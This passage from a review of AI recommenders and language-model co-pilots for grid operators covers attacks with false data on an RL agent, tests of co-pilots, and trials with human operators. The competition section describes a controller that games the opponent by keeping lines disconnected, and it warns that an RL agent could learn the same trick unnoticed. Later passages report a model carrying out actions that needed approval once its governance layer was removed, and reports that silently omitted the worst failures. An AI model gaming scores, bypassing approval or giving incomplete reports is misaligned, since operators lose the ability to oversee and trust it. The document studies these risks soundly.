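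A changed decision is less serious if the new action resembles the old one, so Tjhay and colleagues also calculate a similarity score between 0 and 1. Let *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> be the number of connections that each action sets. Let *m* be the number that both set in the same way, and *h* the number that both set but to different busbars. If both actions affect only the same substation, the score is

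$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1+\frac{1}{2}\left(m+\frac{h}{2}\right)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)\right].$$

Two actions that each set four connections and differ in one of them score 0.94. The score does not measure the effect on the grid. Moving that one line to the other busbar could cause an overload. Two actions that differ only by a complete exchange of the two busbars are electrically identical, but they score only 0.75.

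Tjhay and colleagues measure resilience by how long the reward falls after the disturbance begins and how long it then takes to rise from its lowest point to its next peak.

They tested a published RL agent on the grid with 14 substations, over 35 episodes of up to 28 days. With a 20% chance of a new random error at each step, the agent kept the grid running about 95% as long as it did with correct data. It also kept more than 90% of its reward and survival time under the small targeted changes. The learned attacker reduced both to less than 30%.

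| False data | Changed decisions per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed decisions | Steps of falling reward | Steps of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 20% chance per step | 6.1 | 0.005 | 479 | 527 |
| Random errors, new one at every step | 33.7 | 0.004 | 431 | 405 |
| Small targeted changes | 1.7 | 0.240 | 476 | 467 |
| Learned attacker | 53.4 | 0.025 | 424 | 518 |

The robustness measures differ clearly between attacks. With 288 steps in a day, the learned attacker changed about 15 decisions a day, while the small targeted changes altered about one every two days. The resilience measures are nearly the same across attacks. Although the learned attacker caused blackouts in less than a third of the normal time, the reward fell and recovered over about the same number of steps as with mild random errors. These figures may not measure recovery from an attack well, because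 a reward that varies with the time of day and the weather will always have a lowest point and a later high point.

The attacker's success may also overstate the danger. Control rooms run a state estimator, a program that compares measurements with each other and rejects those that do not fit. Tjhay and colleagues chose the 10% limit because earlier research had found that a state estimator could miss changes of that size. A sudden reading of zero or an enormous flow on a line should be much easier to detect.

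These tests matter for assistants as well as for autonomous agents. If the false data reach only the agent, an operator with correct measurements on another screen might notice that a recommendation makes no sense. But if all the screens use the same false data, the operator's approval offers little protection. Tjhay and colleagues do not specify what scores an agent would need before a TSO could consider it safe, and want to set those thresholds with decision-makers.

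### The 2026 competition and an opponent that gives up

INESC TEC's *AI Competitions* announced three open competitions for 2026, one for each of the project's sectors. The grid competition used an environment derived from the 2023 one, with an opponent that could attack 22 lines in three regions. Operation counted for 80% of the score and the use of renewable energy for 20%. Agents earned no points for warnings, so the competition was for agents that act alone, although the project is about sharing control with operators.

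*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries. The entry completed 189 of the 208 weeks (91%) in the final test and made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds each. A later version of a 2023 entry had completed 150 of 208 weeks on the earlier environment, although the rules have changed since then.

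The controller takes candidate actions from a library of 907 substation arrangements, a screening of possible line disconnections, and an optimiser that calculates redispatch, curtailment and battery use. It simulates each candidate for ten minutes and compares the results using a cost function. A line at 90% of its limit lowers the cost by 0.01, while a line at 110% raises it by at least 2, so removing an overload nearly always takes priority over creating more spare capacity elsewhere. The controller then tries combining the best actions from different regions.

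None of its parts uses machine learning. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried adding it in three ways. A network that proposed extra actions brought no detectable improvement, a learned ranking of the candidates only matched the hand-written ranking, and a policy that chose actions directly became worse with training. They limit their conclusion to the models they tested, but the result is consistent with TenneT's experience that search and simulation can work without a trained agent.

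Part of the controller's success comes from a loophole. The opponent cancels an attack if any of the lines it could attack in that region is already disconnected. The controller therefore disconnects one such line in each region whenever the grid is not heavily loaded, and keeps it disconnected. Over 764 simulated weeks, the opponent carried out only 62 attacks, and the controller completed 706 weeks. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues switched off the deliberate disconnections, attacks rose to 2,378 and the controller completed 679 weeks, 27 fewer, so most of its performance does not depend on the loophole.

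On a real grid the same behaviour would be harmful. A storm can still hit a region where one line is already out, and the grid would have less of the redundancy that N-1 security depends on. Krame Kadurha and colleagues knew about the rule and disclose it, but an RL agent could discover the same trick by trial and error, and its developers might notice only a higher score.

If the assistant had to give a reason for disconnecting three lines that had nothing wrong with them, an operator would have a good chance of catching the mistake. Without a reason, the operator might accept the recommendation, since disconnecting a line is a normal remedial action. This is a practical argument for explanations, and for testing an agent against several kinds of opponent before anyone relies on its advice.

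### From the project to a control room

LF Energy has adopted AINETUS as a "Sandbox" project, a stage for early work. It plans to connect AINETUS with OperatorFabric so that recommendations can appear among an operator's other tasks. RTE's researchers had suggested OperatorFabric as a basis for hypervision. AINETUS should remain available after AI4REALNET ends, and later uses could include voltage control and alarm management.

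The project planned releases for March and September 2026 and March 2027, and intended to integrate the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. LF Energy's project page has no result for that integration and lists the detailed roadmap as still under development. A successful integration would show only that the components work together on RTE's computers. Live use would also require current grid data, protection against cyberattacks and a connection to the control room's other tools.

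AI-EFFECT, a related EU project, could help with the testing. It is linking laboratories in several countries, including Denmark and Germany, into a facility where developers can test and certify AI for the energy sector, according to CORDIS. The AI4REALNET partners have mentioned a possible collaboration. In Germany, DLR's *Artificial intelligence for the safe and secure control of critical power grids* describes a one-year project in 2025 that investigated how machine learning could automate grid control while guaranteeing safety and data quality.

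## Language-model co-pilots for grid operators

Operators have many questions that an RL recommender cannot answer, because it takes in the state of the grid as numbers and returns switching actions from a fixed set. They may need to know what a burst of alarms means, which procedure applies, or whether a line can go out of service on Thursday. They can ask such questions in ordinary words if the co-pilot uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The co-pilot interprets the request, chooses a tool that can answer it, such as a power-flow program or an optimiser, runs the tool and explains the result.

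A language model generates text that is likely to follow from what came before, so it can state a wrong number as fluently as a right one. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives the example of a misreported voltage limit, which can carry over into a dispatch decision. The usual solution is to have trusted tools calculate every number, so the model only selects tools and writes the text around their results.

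### One request through GridMind

GridMind is a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025), in *GridMind*, describe how it divides the work. One agent schedules power plants, another tests the loss of single elements, and a planner passes each request to the right one. They publish a log of what happened when a user typed "solve 118", which asks for the cheapest safe way to run a standard test grid with 118 substations:

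1. The language model interpreted the request and called the scheduling function, which took about three seconds.
2. The program loaded the grid data, including 99 loads that add up to 4,242 MW.
3. An optimiser calculated the plant outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost within the limits on lines and voltages. This took 3.4 seconds.
4. A checking routine rated the solution 7.2 out of 10.
5. The model turned the stored results into a report with the cost, the voltages, the loading of the busiest line and suggestions for further study. This took another 26 seconds.

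GridMind keeps the solved grid in memory, so the user can then raise the load at one substation or ask which failures would be most serious.

In the logged report, the plants produce 3,868 MW, 374 MW less than the load, which is impossible on a working grid. According to Jin and colleagues, GridMind accepts a mismatch of no more than 0.0001 per unit, or 0.01 MW on the usual base of 100 megavolt-amperes, and otherwise tries again or asks the user. Here it did neither, and the model's report noted the gap and suggested possible causes without resolving it. The optimiser probably made no mistake. The paper lists 54 generators for this grid but the log counts 53, so the program may have left one plant out of the total.

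In a second example, GridMind simulated the loss of each of the grid's 186 lines and transformers. It found no overloads but 665 cases of a voltage outside its limits. It advised the user to clear up the mismatch first, then raise the voltage set-points of nearby generators, switch in capacitor banks and adjust a transformer.

No tool had calculated what these measures would do. The tools in the 2025 version could solve a grid, change a load and simulate an outage, but none could switch a capacitor bank or adjust a transformer. The recommendations in this example came from the language model, although Kibaek Kim says in *GridMind*, Argonne National Laboratory's feature story about the project, that "all numerical results and recommendations come from trusted, tested tools".

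Jin and colleagues tested GridMind with six models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. All six solved the scheduling problem on the 118-substation grid every time. In a second test, each model had to name the five most critical lines. Five models chose the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini named line 9 instead of line 6 and reported 165%.

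This task had no reference answer. If both figures came from the power-flow program, as the design requires, the 165% must belong to line 9, the only line missing from the other lists. The five models that agreed would then all have missed the worst case.

### eGridGPT and an alarm tool

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), planned stricter checks for its own assistant. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes in the operator's question, live measurements, an estimate of the grid's current state and the results of N-1 analysis. Its developers would also train it on grid standards and each company's procedures.

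The language model first drafts suggestions that the operator does not see. A digital twin, a simulation that follows the real grid, tests them and passes on only the workable ones. The operator can then add a complication, such as a failed communication link, and the twin tests the suggestions again. A second filter removes any suggestion that could cause a major disruption, and the operator chooses from what is left. Under this design, every recommendation would be tested in simulation, unlike GridMind's advice about capacitors.

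Choi and colleagues tested a language model only on a clerical task, matching equipment names between the grid models used for real-time operation and for planning. The names often differ, and matching them takes staff several weeks. Mistral 7B, a small open language model, did it within a minute. A simulation based on the matched data closely followed the original, though the researchers give no error rate for the matching.

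Slides by NREL (2025) show a sample answer to an operator asking how far the flow on a transmission path can rise. The path carries 2,453 MW and has a rating of 3,675 MW, so the flow can rise *by* 1,222 MW. The answer reads "Path YY can increase to 1,224 MW", which is 2 MW off and has the wrong preposition. An operator would probably notice, because 1,224 MW is less than the path already carries. On a path that carries 1,000 MW and has a rating of 2,500 MW, the same slip would give "can increase to 1,500 MW", which looks reasonable but understates the available capacity by 1,000 MW.

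The laboratory has also developed an alarm tool called SEA-IT (SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool). SCADA is the system a control room uses to receive measurements and send commands. Operators can face 1,000 alarms an hour, according to *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025). SEA-IT combines the alarms with operating instructions and can call other programs to run simulations.

In Kroposki's example, several substations have stopped sending measurements, lines are overloading and the frequency is falling. SEA-IT warns that an energy emergency may be developing and retrieves the procedure for it. It also prompts the operator to choose yes or no for three actions: restarting the data link, rerunning the power-flow calculation, and changing power plant output through automatic generation control.

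Mistakenly approving either of the first two proposals would do little harm, but mistakenly approving the third could make the emergency worse. Since all three look alike, an operator in a hurry could easily approve them together. The order also matters, because a power-flow calculation run before the data link is restored would lack measurements from the area in trouble. The operator's answer is the last check on each proposal, so the interface should at least make the risky one stand out.

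By June 2026, SEA-IT had a dashboard and used a model installed on the laboratory's own computers, according to *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026). Choi lists several obstacles to using such tools in control rooms: confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training, security rules lead companies to avoid cloud services, and extreme events may occur that were not in a model's training data. The American research institute EPRI has a similar tool, aLLarMa. According to EPRI's slides (2026), it answers plain-English questions about alarms and helps operators find the urgent ones.

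### Outage requests at CAISO

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, uses a language-model assistant daily, though for a narrower job. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) reported the start of the pilot in July 2025. CAISO first used the assistant, Genie, made by the software company OATI, for outage requests, in which companies ask to take a power plant or line out of service, for example for maintenance.

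In OATI's announcement, CAISO vice president Khaled Abdul-Rahman said that operators would test the product later that year, and that freeing up time for other tasks could make a real difference to them. The pilot was meant to determine how much generative AI could speed up a process that involves tables, free text and long reviews. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes months of listening sessions with more than 200 CAISO staff, after which OATI trained Genie's models on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. The article quotes one person involved as saying "we're not really doing predictions here".

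*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that Genie was in production by the summer of 2026. The article, by OATI executive Khuhro, summarises a conference talk by CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan. CAISO oversees grid reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role it receives more than 700 new outage requests a day. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time, or roughly three and a half minutes per request.

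Each night, Genie analyses more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It checks the modelling and the effect on the market, compares each request with past outages and flags anything unusual. Another agent answers questions about procedures and cites the documents it used. Reviewers see the evidence and make the decisions.

Khuhro does not report how many of the 40 hours CAISO saves or how many problems Genie misses. Misses are the greater danger because reviewers may look less closely at unflagged requests. When the audience asked about misses, the panel recommended comparing the results with classical methods and keeping people as a second check.

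### From summaries to remedial actions

Genie mostly summarises and looks things up. If it summarises a request wrongly, the reviewer can open the original and see the mistake. A recommended remedial action is harder to check because there is no original to compare it with, so someone has to simulate it to find out whether it works.

| Assistant | Main task | Remedial actions | Most advanced published use |
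|---|---|---|---|
| GridMind | Runs grid studies and explains them | Suggests some without simulating them | Standard test grids |
| eGridGPT | Supports operators' decisions | Would simulate each one first | Matching equipment names |
| SEA-IT | Explains alarms | Proposes some as yes-or-no questions | Dashboard at the laboratory |
| Genie | Reviews outage requests | None | Daily use at CAISO |

The assistant in daily use is the one that proposes no remedial actions.

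Some researchers train language models to choose the actions themselves. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to imitate an optimiser's decisions about which lines to disconnect, then trains it further to prefer plans with better voltages. The model writes each plan in a fixed format so that ordinary grid software can check it before an operator uses it. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) instead uses a language model to help train a reinforcement-learning agent. The language model reviews the agent's past actions and proposes safer ones for it to learn from.

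### How well the models choose what to study

Even when simulation tools work perfectly, someone has to decide which cases to simulate. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this. The test grid had 39 substations and a total of 46 lines and transformers, any two of which could fail together, giving 1,035 possible double failures. Each agent could simulate 80 of them and had to report the 20 worst. The researchers repeated the test on eight versions of the grid.

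| Method | Share of the 20 worst failures simulated and reported |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule: start with the most heavily loaded lines | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R-35B | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1% |

One of the models' tools ranked the double failures by the same loading measure as the fixed rule. A model could have matched the 52% by simulating the first 80 on that list. Qwen3.5 did no better than chance. It got the same results as a script that followed a different ranking, based on estimates of where the power would go after each failure. Command-R-35B found 13% of the worst failures but submitted a report in only one of the eight cases. None of the models tried redispatch to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for it.

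The results apply to one small grid and to models available in June 2026, and newer models may choose better cases to simulate. But these models overlooked most of the dangerous cases even though their simulations were correct. GPT-5.5's reports each listed 20 accurately simulated failures but omitted, on average, 14 of the 20 worst, and an operator reading one would not have learned that they were missing.

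Models did much better on tasks that told them exactly what to calculate. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) set 41 small engineering problems and had a program recalculate each answer. In June 2026, the coding agents Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Cursor, running Composer 2.5, both averaged 0.97 out of 1 on the published problems and at least 0.99 on newly generated ones. Four cheaper or open models scored between 0.66 and 0.93 in one software framework and between 0.44 and 0.85 in another. One wrong answer was a fault current a thousand times too small.

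A control room that cannot use cloud services may have to run an open model itself, so the lower scores may be more relevant to it than those of the leading models. The software around the model also affects the score. GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 in one framework and 0.44 in the other, so a TSO would have to test the complete assistant, not just the model.

### Errors that correct tools leave in place

Having tools supply the numbers prevents a common error. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. Ordinary program code between the model and the twin restricts the model to approved tools and a limited number of steps, and requires the operator's approval for any action with side effects. The code also inserts every number in an answer directly from a tool's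 result, together with its unit, the quantity it measures and the time it refers to.

When the researchers removed this layer, tool results supported the numbers in only 39.2% of the model's answers. With the layer in place, the rules held in all 1,416 test runs across four language models. If the runs were independent, a true failure rate of about 0.2% would give a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so the researchers give 99.8% as an approximate lower bound on reliability. However, the runs were not fully independent, because they repeated the same 118 tasks 12 times each.

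In a separate series of 590 runs, the main model completed 93.7% of its tasks, so about 37 runs failed even though every rule held and every number came from a tool.

This can happen when the model runs the wrong study. Suppose an operator asks whether a line can go out of service on Thursday afternoon, and the model uses Wednesday's forecast. The power-flow program correctly calculates a highest loading of 91%, but for the wrong day. Printing the time beside the number, as the Greek assistant does, at least gives the operator a chance to notice.

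The data can also be wrong. In GridMind's log, the busiest line on the test grid carried about 4% of its limit, and no single failure caused an overload. The comparison of six models, however, reported overloads of 137% and 165% on the same grid. The two results almost certainly used different line limits, and the 4% figure suggests that the limits in the log were placeholders. If the limits are set far too high, even a perfect solver will report that every outage is safe.

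A third kind of error comes from constraints that the tools do not model. A co-pilot's power-flow program, like an optimiser, leaves out the constraints that RWTH Aachen's researchers listed, such as staff availability or the procedure for restoring the grid after a blackout. A language model could help because it can read maintenance notes and written procedures, which an optimiser cannot use. But it could also overlook a relevant note and still write a convincing justification for the action.

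The text around a number can also be wrong, as in NREL's "increase to". Trashchenkov points out that someone skimming a well-written explanation will not see that the proposed action breaks a physical limit, because the mistake appears only when a program recalculates the result. A TSO could require the assistant to attach a simulation of the exact action it proposes, with the assumptions and the date, and to list the failures it did not check. These requirements would have exposed GridMind's untested advice and the gaps in GPT-5.5's report, but not the faulty line limits, which would also have distorted the new simulation.

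Requiring approval prevents the model from acting on such errors by itself. Without the governing layer, the Greek assistant's model carried out the action in all 45 runs that should have needed approval. The layer made the model wait for the operator's approval, but the operator would still have to recognise a bad proposal.

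## What tests with human operators have shown

Only tests with people can show whether operators recognise a bad proposal, and researchers have published very few such tests for the grid. One user test of a grid recommender involved eight operators at TenneT, and another involved one research engineer in the United States. In a larger experiment, students ran a simulated chemical plant. None of the three studies compared a person working with the AI to the AI working alone.

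### Eight operators try GridOptions

Viebahn and colleagues tested GridOptions, TenneT's tool for choosing the next day's switching schedule, in the control room with one operator at a time. The tool's entire user group in 2025, eight senior operators, took part.

Each operator filled in a questionnaire on trust and worked through a guided task with 11 steps. At each step the researchers recorded whether the operator found the right action in the interface without help, found it with help, or failed. No operator failed a step, and four needed no help. Two asked a question only at the end, about the substation diagrams, and the other two asked more often.

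Three of the eight operators then did a few broader tasks in their own way in a second, recorded session, and afterwards rated workload and usability. The researchers chose two of them for their excellent results in the guided task, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not distort the ratings. They added a third operator with weaker results to see whether this made a difference.

| Measure | Operators | Score (0 to 100) |
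|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust | 8 | 69.2 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0.0 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 3 | 100 |
| Similarity between operators' steps | 3 | 99.3 |

The study cannot show whether GridOptions improved operators' decisions. The task score measures whether operators could navigate the tool, not whether they chose a good schedule for the grid, and nobody did the same tasks without GridOptions.

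The workload score comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with scales for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the user's own performance. To average 0.0 with no variation, all three operators must have given the most favourable rating on practically every scale. Planning a day's switching must take some mental effort, so they were probably rating how easy the tool was to operate. The study is also meant as a baseline for later versions, but zero is the lowest possible score, so it can't be used to show that a later version reduces workload.

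Usability comes from the System Usability Scale, ten statements that users rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Half of them praise the system and half criticise it. The standard formula is

$$\text{score}=2.5\left[\sum_{\text{positive}}(x_i-1)+\sum_{\text{negative}}(5-x_i)\right],$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the rating of statement *i*. The operators gave GridOptions high marks on nearly everything, but only 3 or 4 for being well integrated. The average might have been lower with all eight operators, because those who had needed the most help would probably have found the tool harder to use.

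The trust score covers more than trust in GridOptions, because the questionnaire asked about familiarity with AI decision support, confidence in it and willingness to use it every day. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they thought AI could help in their work.

The recordings give some evidence of how carefully operators check the tool's proposals. All three operators first looked at which lines would overload if they changed nothing, then picked a promising strategy and checked the line loadings under it. An operator who works like this has a good chance of noticing that a strategy leaves a line overloaded, but not that it depends on a wrong forecast.

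The tasks contained no poor advice, so the study did not test how operators would respond to it. Viebahn and colleagues point this out and suggest including poor advice in later tests. They also expect that operators with less trust in AI might behave differently, and that a stressful situation could change the results. The operators made few mistakes, so the study gives little evidence of how well they would recover from one. It is also unknown whether using the tool builds trust in people who start with little.

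### The checking that the workload score left out

Operators' ordinary shifts involve much more checking than the test did. Koster watched eight TenneT operators, both senior and regular, over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. Once, congestion appeared that no forecast had predicted. The senior operator quickly isolated part of the grid to relieve it, which temporarily put the system at greater risk, and then searched several separate programs for the cause. The forecasts came only every one to three hours and did not include the cause of a predicted problem.

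According to Koster, operators cross-check what their tools show because they are responsible for the outcome, and this checking takes a lot of time and concentration. The habit makes them less likely to approve an assistant's recommendations blindly. But if they check every recommendation just as thoroughly, the assistant may save them little work. Koster observed a single working day, and none of this evidence comes from a controlled trial.

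Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) found similarly mixed views when they surveyed 15 Nordic operators for *Operator Perspectives and Attitudes to Evolving Tasks and Tools*. The operators considered automation essential because a more volatile grid needs more active balancing, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some of their hesitation came from past experience with too many tools and outdated systems, so operators may distrust even a good assistant.

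### One engineer and a contingency recommender

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tested a recommender called ACAT (AI-Based Contingency Action Tool) in a simulated control room. Operators check N-1 security with contingency analysis, which simulates possible failures. When this analysis finds a violation, ACAT uses a neural network and a corrective-action algorithm to recommend a sequence of control actions.

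In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT with only one participant because operators were hard to recruit during the COVID-19 pandemic. The participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience of real-time control-room operation. After a training session, the engineer solved six scenarios with ACAT and the same six without it, never seeing a scenario twice on the same day. In each trial, which took about ten minutes, the engineer had to find the violation, choose a remedy and carry it out on the simulated grid.

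ACAT brought no measurable benefit. Without it, the engineer was slightly faster and took slightly fewer actions, but neither difference was statistically significant. Six pairs of trials could hardly have produced a significant result, because on a simple sign test one condition would have to come out ahead in all six to reach the usual 5% level. Chance alone produces a split of five to one or greater, in either direction, about 22% of the time.

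The researchers estimated the engineer's mental load from the time between heartbeats, which varies less when a person is concentrating hard. The variation decreased between the third and fifth minutes of the trials both with and without ACAT, but slightly earlier with it. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that the engineer distrusted the recommendations and spent effort assessing them. After the fifth minute, when the engineer was carrying out the remedy, the load was high with or without ACAT.

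On a scale of 1 to 5, the engineer rated several components of trust, such as whether the system was reliable and understandable. ACAT's averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.3. In at least four of the six scenarios, the engineer trusted it less than the operations manual, and often ignored its advice.

One reason was that ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, so the engineer had to translate each recommendation before using it. Another was that its proposals departed from normal operating practice. ACAT was an early prototype, and one person's reaction to it is not enough to establish how operators respond to recommenders in general. But the trial revealed problems that a simulator score would have missed, since an agent gets the same score whether it calls a substation by name or by number.

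Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that making a system more transparent may not be enough to gain trust, and that its recommendations may also have to improve. This is plausible for ACAT, whose user had good reasons to doubt it. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) also describe the engineer as a pilot participant. The laboratory planned a larger study with several engineers.

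### Students, alarms and a simulated chemical plant

The largest experiment close to the subject used a simulated formaldehyde plant, not a power grid. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 students run the plant. The students knew little about chemical engineering or control rooms. The paper reports 23 students without AI and 25 with it, which adds up to 48, so one of the figures must be wrong.

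Both groups could open written procedures for each alarm on the screen. The AI group also had a suggestion box that showed the likely cause of the fault and the steps to take. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the fault and a safe range for the control setting. An agent trained with deep RL then calculated an exact value. The box showed this value if it lay within the safe range and otherwise showed only the range. A grid recommender could use the same safeguard by having a conventional power-flow program check a neural network's output.

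Each student worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the student had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand.
2. The main nitrogen source failed. The student had to switch to a backup and slow a pump until the backup was running.
3. A temperature control failed and a flood of alarms followed. Adjusting the cooling water did not help, so the student had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor safe while a field worker dealt with the fault.

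The students with AI reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and set the controls more accurately, but the final outcomes for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The researchers compared averages on a chart and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

The paper contradicts itself on two important points. The detailed results show higher overall performance in the group without AI, but the discussion reports better performance in the AI group. The results and discussion both report lower situational awareness with AI, meaning a poorer grasp of what was happening in the plant, but the conclusion reports an increase. The detailed results deserve more weight than the conclusion. If they are right, the suggestions helped students act faster, but the students understood less of what was happening, which would leave them poorly prepared to respond when a suggestion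 was wrong.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the students looked. During critical alarms, those in the AI group concentrated on the suggestion box and the controls and paid less attention to the written procedures. But individuals differed widely, with some following only the suggestions, some using only the procedures, and some checking one against the other. The group average therefore doesn't show that some people may rely on the AI too much while others ignore it.

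The advice was hardest to use during the alarm flood, when students needed it most. Abbas and colleagues report that students using the AI had difficulty recovering the plant and following the recommended values precisely. The agent calculated each value for the state of the plant at that moment, so the value could be out of date if a student was slow to act on it. The suggestion box also blinked whenever the advice changed, which may have been another distraction.

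The researchers propose that the agent should allow for human delay, and that the system could carry out some recoveries itself once the operator confirms them. A switching action on a grid usually stays valid longer than an exact valve setting, so delay may matter less there. But a burst of alarms after a line fails could distract a grid operator in much the same way.

Students whose settings stayed closer to the agent's values generally recovered faster. This does not prove that following the advice caused the faster recovery, because more capable students may have been better at both. Abbas and colleagues also treated the agent's values as optimal and counted every departure from them as an error. A student who copied every value without thinking would have had a perfect score, which makes over-reliance impossible to detect.

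The experiment also produced a program that predicts when a person will fail, as other programs do for agents. It used the plant's measurements, the alarms and the student's actions to identify failures during the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy. Abbas and colleagues suggest it could warn the operator or supervisor, or offer to take over a task.

In an older experiment they cite, 32 graduate students used a decision-support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear power plant. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%. This suggests that good advice can help people in a control room, though the participants were again students and only had to identify a procedure.

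### How a team can do worse than its agent

A decisive trial for the grid would have to run the same scenarios with the operator alone, the agent alone and both together. Comparing the operator with and without the assistant shows only whether the assistant helps. A TSO deciding whether to require an operator's approval for the agent's actions needs to know whether the operator improves on the agent.

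All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a trial has 100 scenarios with congestion. Operators working alone resolve 80 of them, and the agent alone resolves 90. When they work together, the operator can spoil a good recommendation, by rejecting it for something worse or by taking too long. The operator can also notice a bad one and find a better remedy. If *A* is the number of scenarios the agent resolves alone, *L* the number of good recommendations lost and *R* the number of bad ones put right, the team resolves

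$$T=A-L+R.$$

| Invented team | Good advice lost (*L*) | Bad advice put right (*R*) | Scenarios resolved (*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything at once | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Distrusts the agent | 9 | 2 | 83 |
| Loses time weighing every proposal | 14 | 1 | 77 |
| Checks quickly and well | 2 | 6 | 94 |

The team that approves everything does exactly as well as the agent alone, so its operator adds nothing. The distrustful team does better than an operator alone but worse than the agent alone, and the slow team does worse than either. Unlike these three, the last team justifies having both an operator and an agent.

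If a trial left out the agent-alone condition, the distrustful team would look like a success, because the assistant raised the operators' result from 80 to 83. The trial would not show that the agent could have resolved 90 by itself.

How much the operator can add also depends on whether the operator and the agent fail in the same scenarios. Suppose the agent fails in 10 of 100 scenarios. A team that always chose the better of the two proposals would resolve 98 scenarios if operators alone can resolve eight of those ten, but only 92 if they can resolve two. Researchers can measure this overlap only if they test both on the same scenarios.

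Operators add less as the agent improves, and they can make a strong agent's results worse. Suppose operators spoil 2% of good recommendations and correct half of the bad ones. If the agent alone would resolve 90 of 100 scenarios, they lose about 2 and gain 5, which raises the total to about 93. If it would resolve 99, they still lose about 2 but gain only half a scenario on average, so the total falls to about 97.5.

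Counting scenarios can be misleading because some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose that spoiling a good recommendation leads to €20,000 of unnecessary redispatch, while failing to correct a bad one leads to a blackout costing €10 million. With the stronger agent, the operators waste about €40,000 and save €5 million on average. A TSO would probably want to keep the operators even though the team resolves fewer scenarios than the agent alone. The trial should therefore record blackouts, overloads and redispatch separately, as well as the overall success rate.

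### Planting bad advice

A good agent makes too few mistakes for a test to show how operators handle them. If it is wrong once in 100 scenarios and each operator works through 20, most operators will never see a bad recommendation, so the researchers have to add some deliberately.

The planted errors should resemble mistakes a real assistant could make, such as using yesterday's forecast, overlooking a maintenance job, or relieving one line by overloading another that the operator can see on a second screen. The operator must be able to discover the error with the information in the room, because otherwise the trial would measure luck. Some information, such as a telephone call from a maintenance crew, should reach only the operator. A simulator that gives the agent and the operator the same data takes away one of the operator's main advantages.

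The trial should also include long stretches without errors, because in normal service operators might see good advice for months. If one recommendation in three is wrong, they will soon distrust them all. When researchers compare the team with the agent, they must either run the agent alone with the same planted errors or exclude those scenarios. Otherwise the comparison would count the planted errors only against the team.

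Operators' behavior also changes during an experiment. An operator who has just caught a bad recommendation will probably check the next few more carefully, so experiments should place the errors at different points for different people. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers the design of such experiments, and its review includes the journal version of the chemical-plant study.

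An operator who has already solved a scenario brings that experience to a second attempt. In the ACAT trial, the engineer became faster simply by getting to know the simulated grid. A test could avoid this problem by having half of the operators work through scenarios 1 to 50 alone and 51 to 100 with the assistant, while the other half do the reverse. The agent would run all 100 by itself.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) used a related design in a game about ordering stock. Each participant played three rounds, each under a different arrangement, assigned at random. In one arrangement the person received recommendations from a conventional algorithm alone, and the other two added a language model. The experiment was designed to test whether people and AI together could achieve gains that neither could achieve alone. The same question applies to grid control rooms, although a grid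 emergency is much harder to stage than an inventory game.

A fourth condition would give operators a better display without any recommendations, much as RTE's researchers had suggested for their own assistant.

The scenarios should cover both slow and fast decisions, because an assistant that helps with one kind could get in the way of the other. In two sessions at TenneT, Koster and colleagues had operators think aloud while they worked, and found that decisions depended heavily on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. The day before, operators have time but poor forecasts, while in real time they know the problem but have to act quickly.

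### How many operators a trial would need

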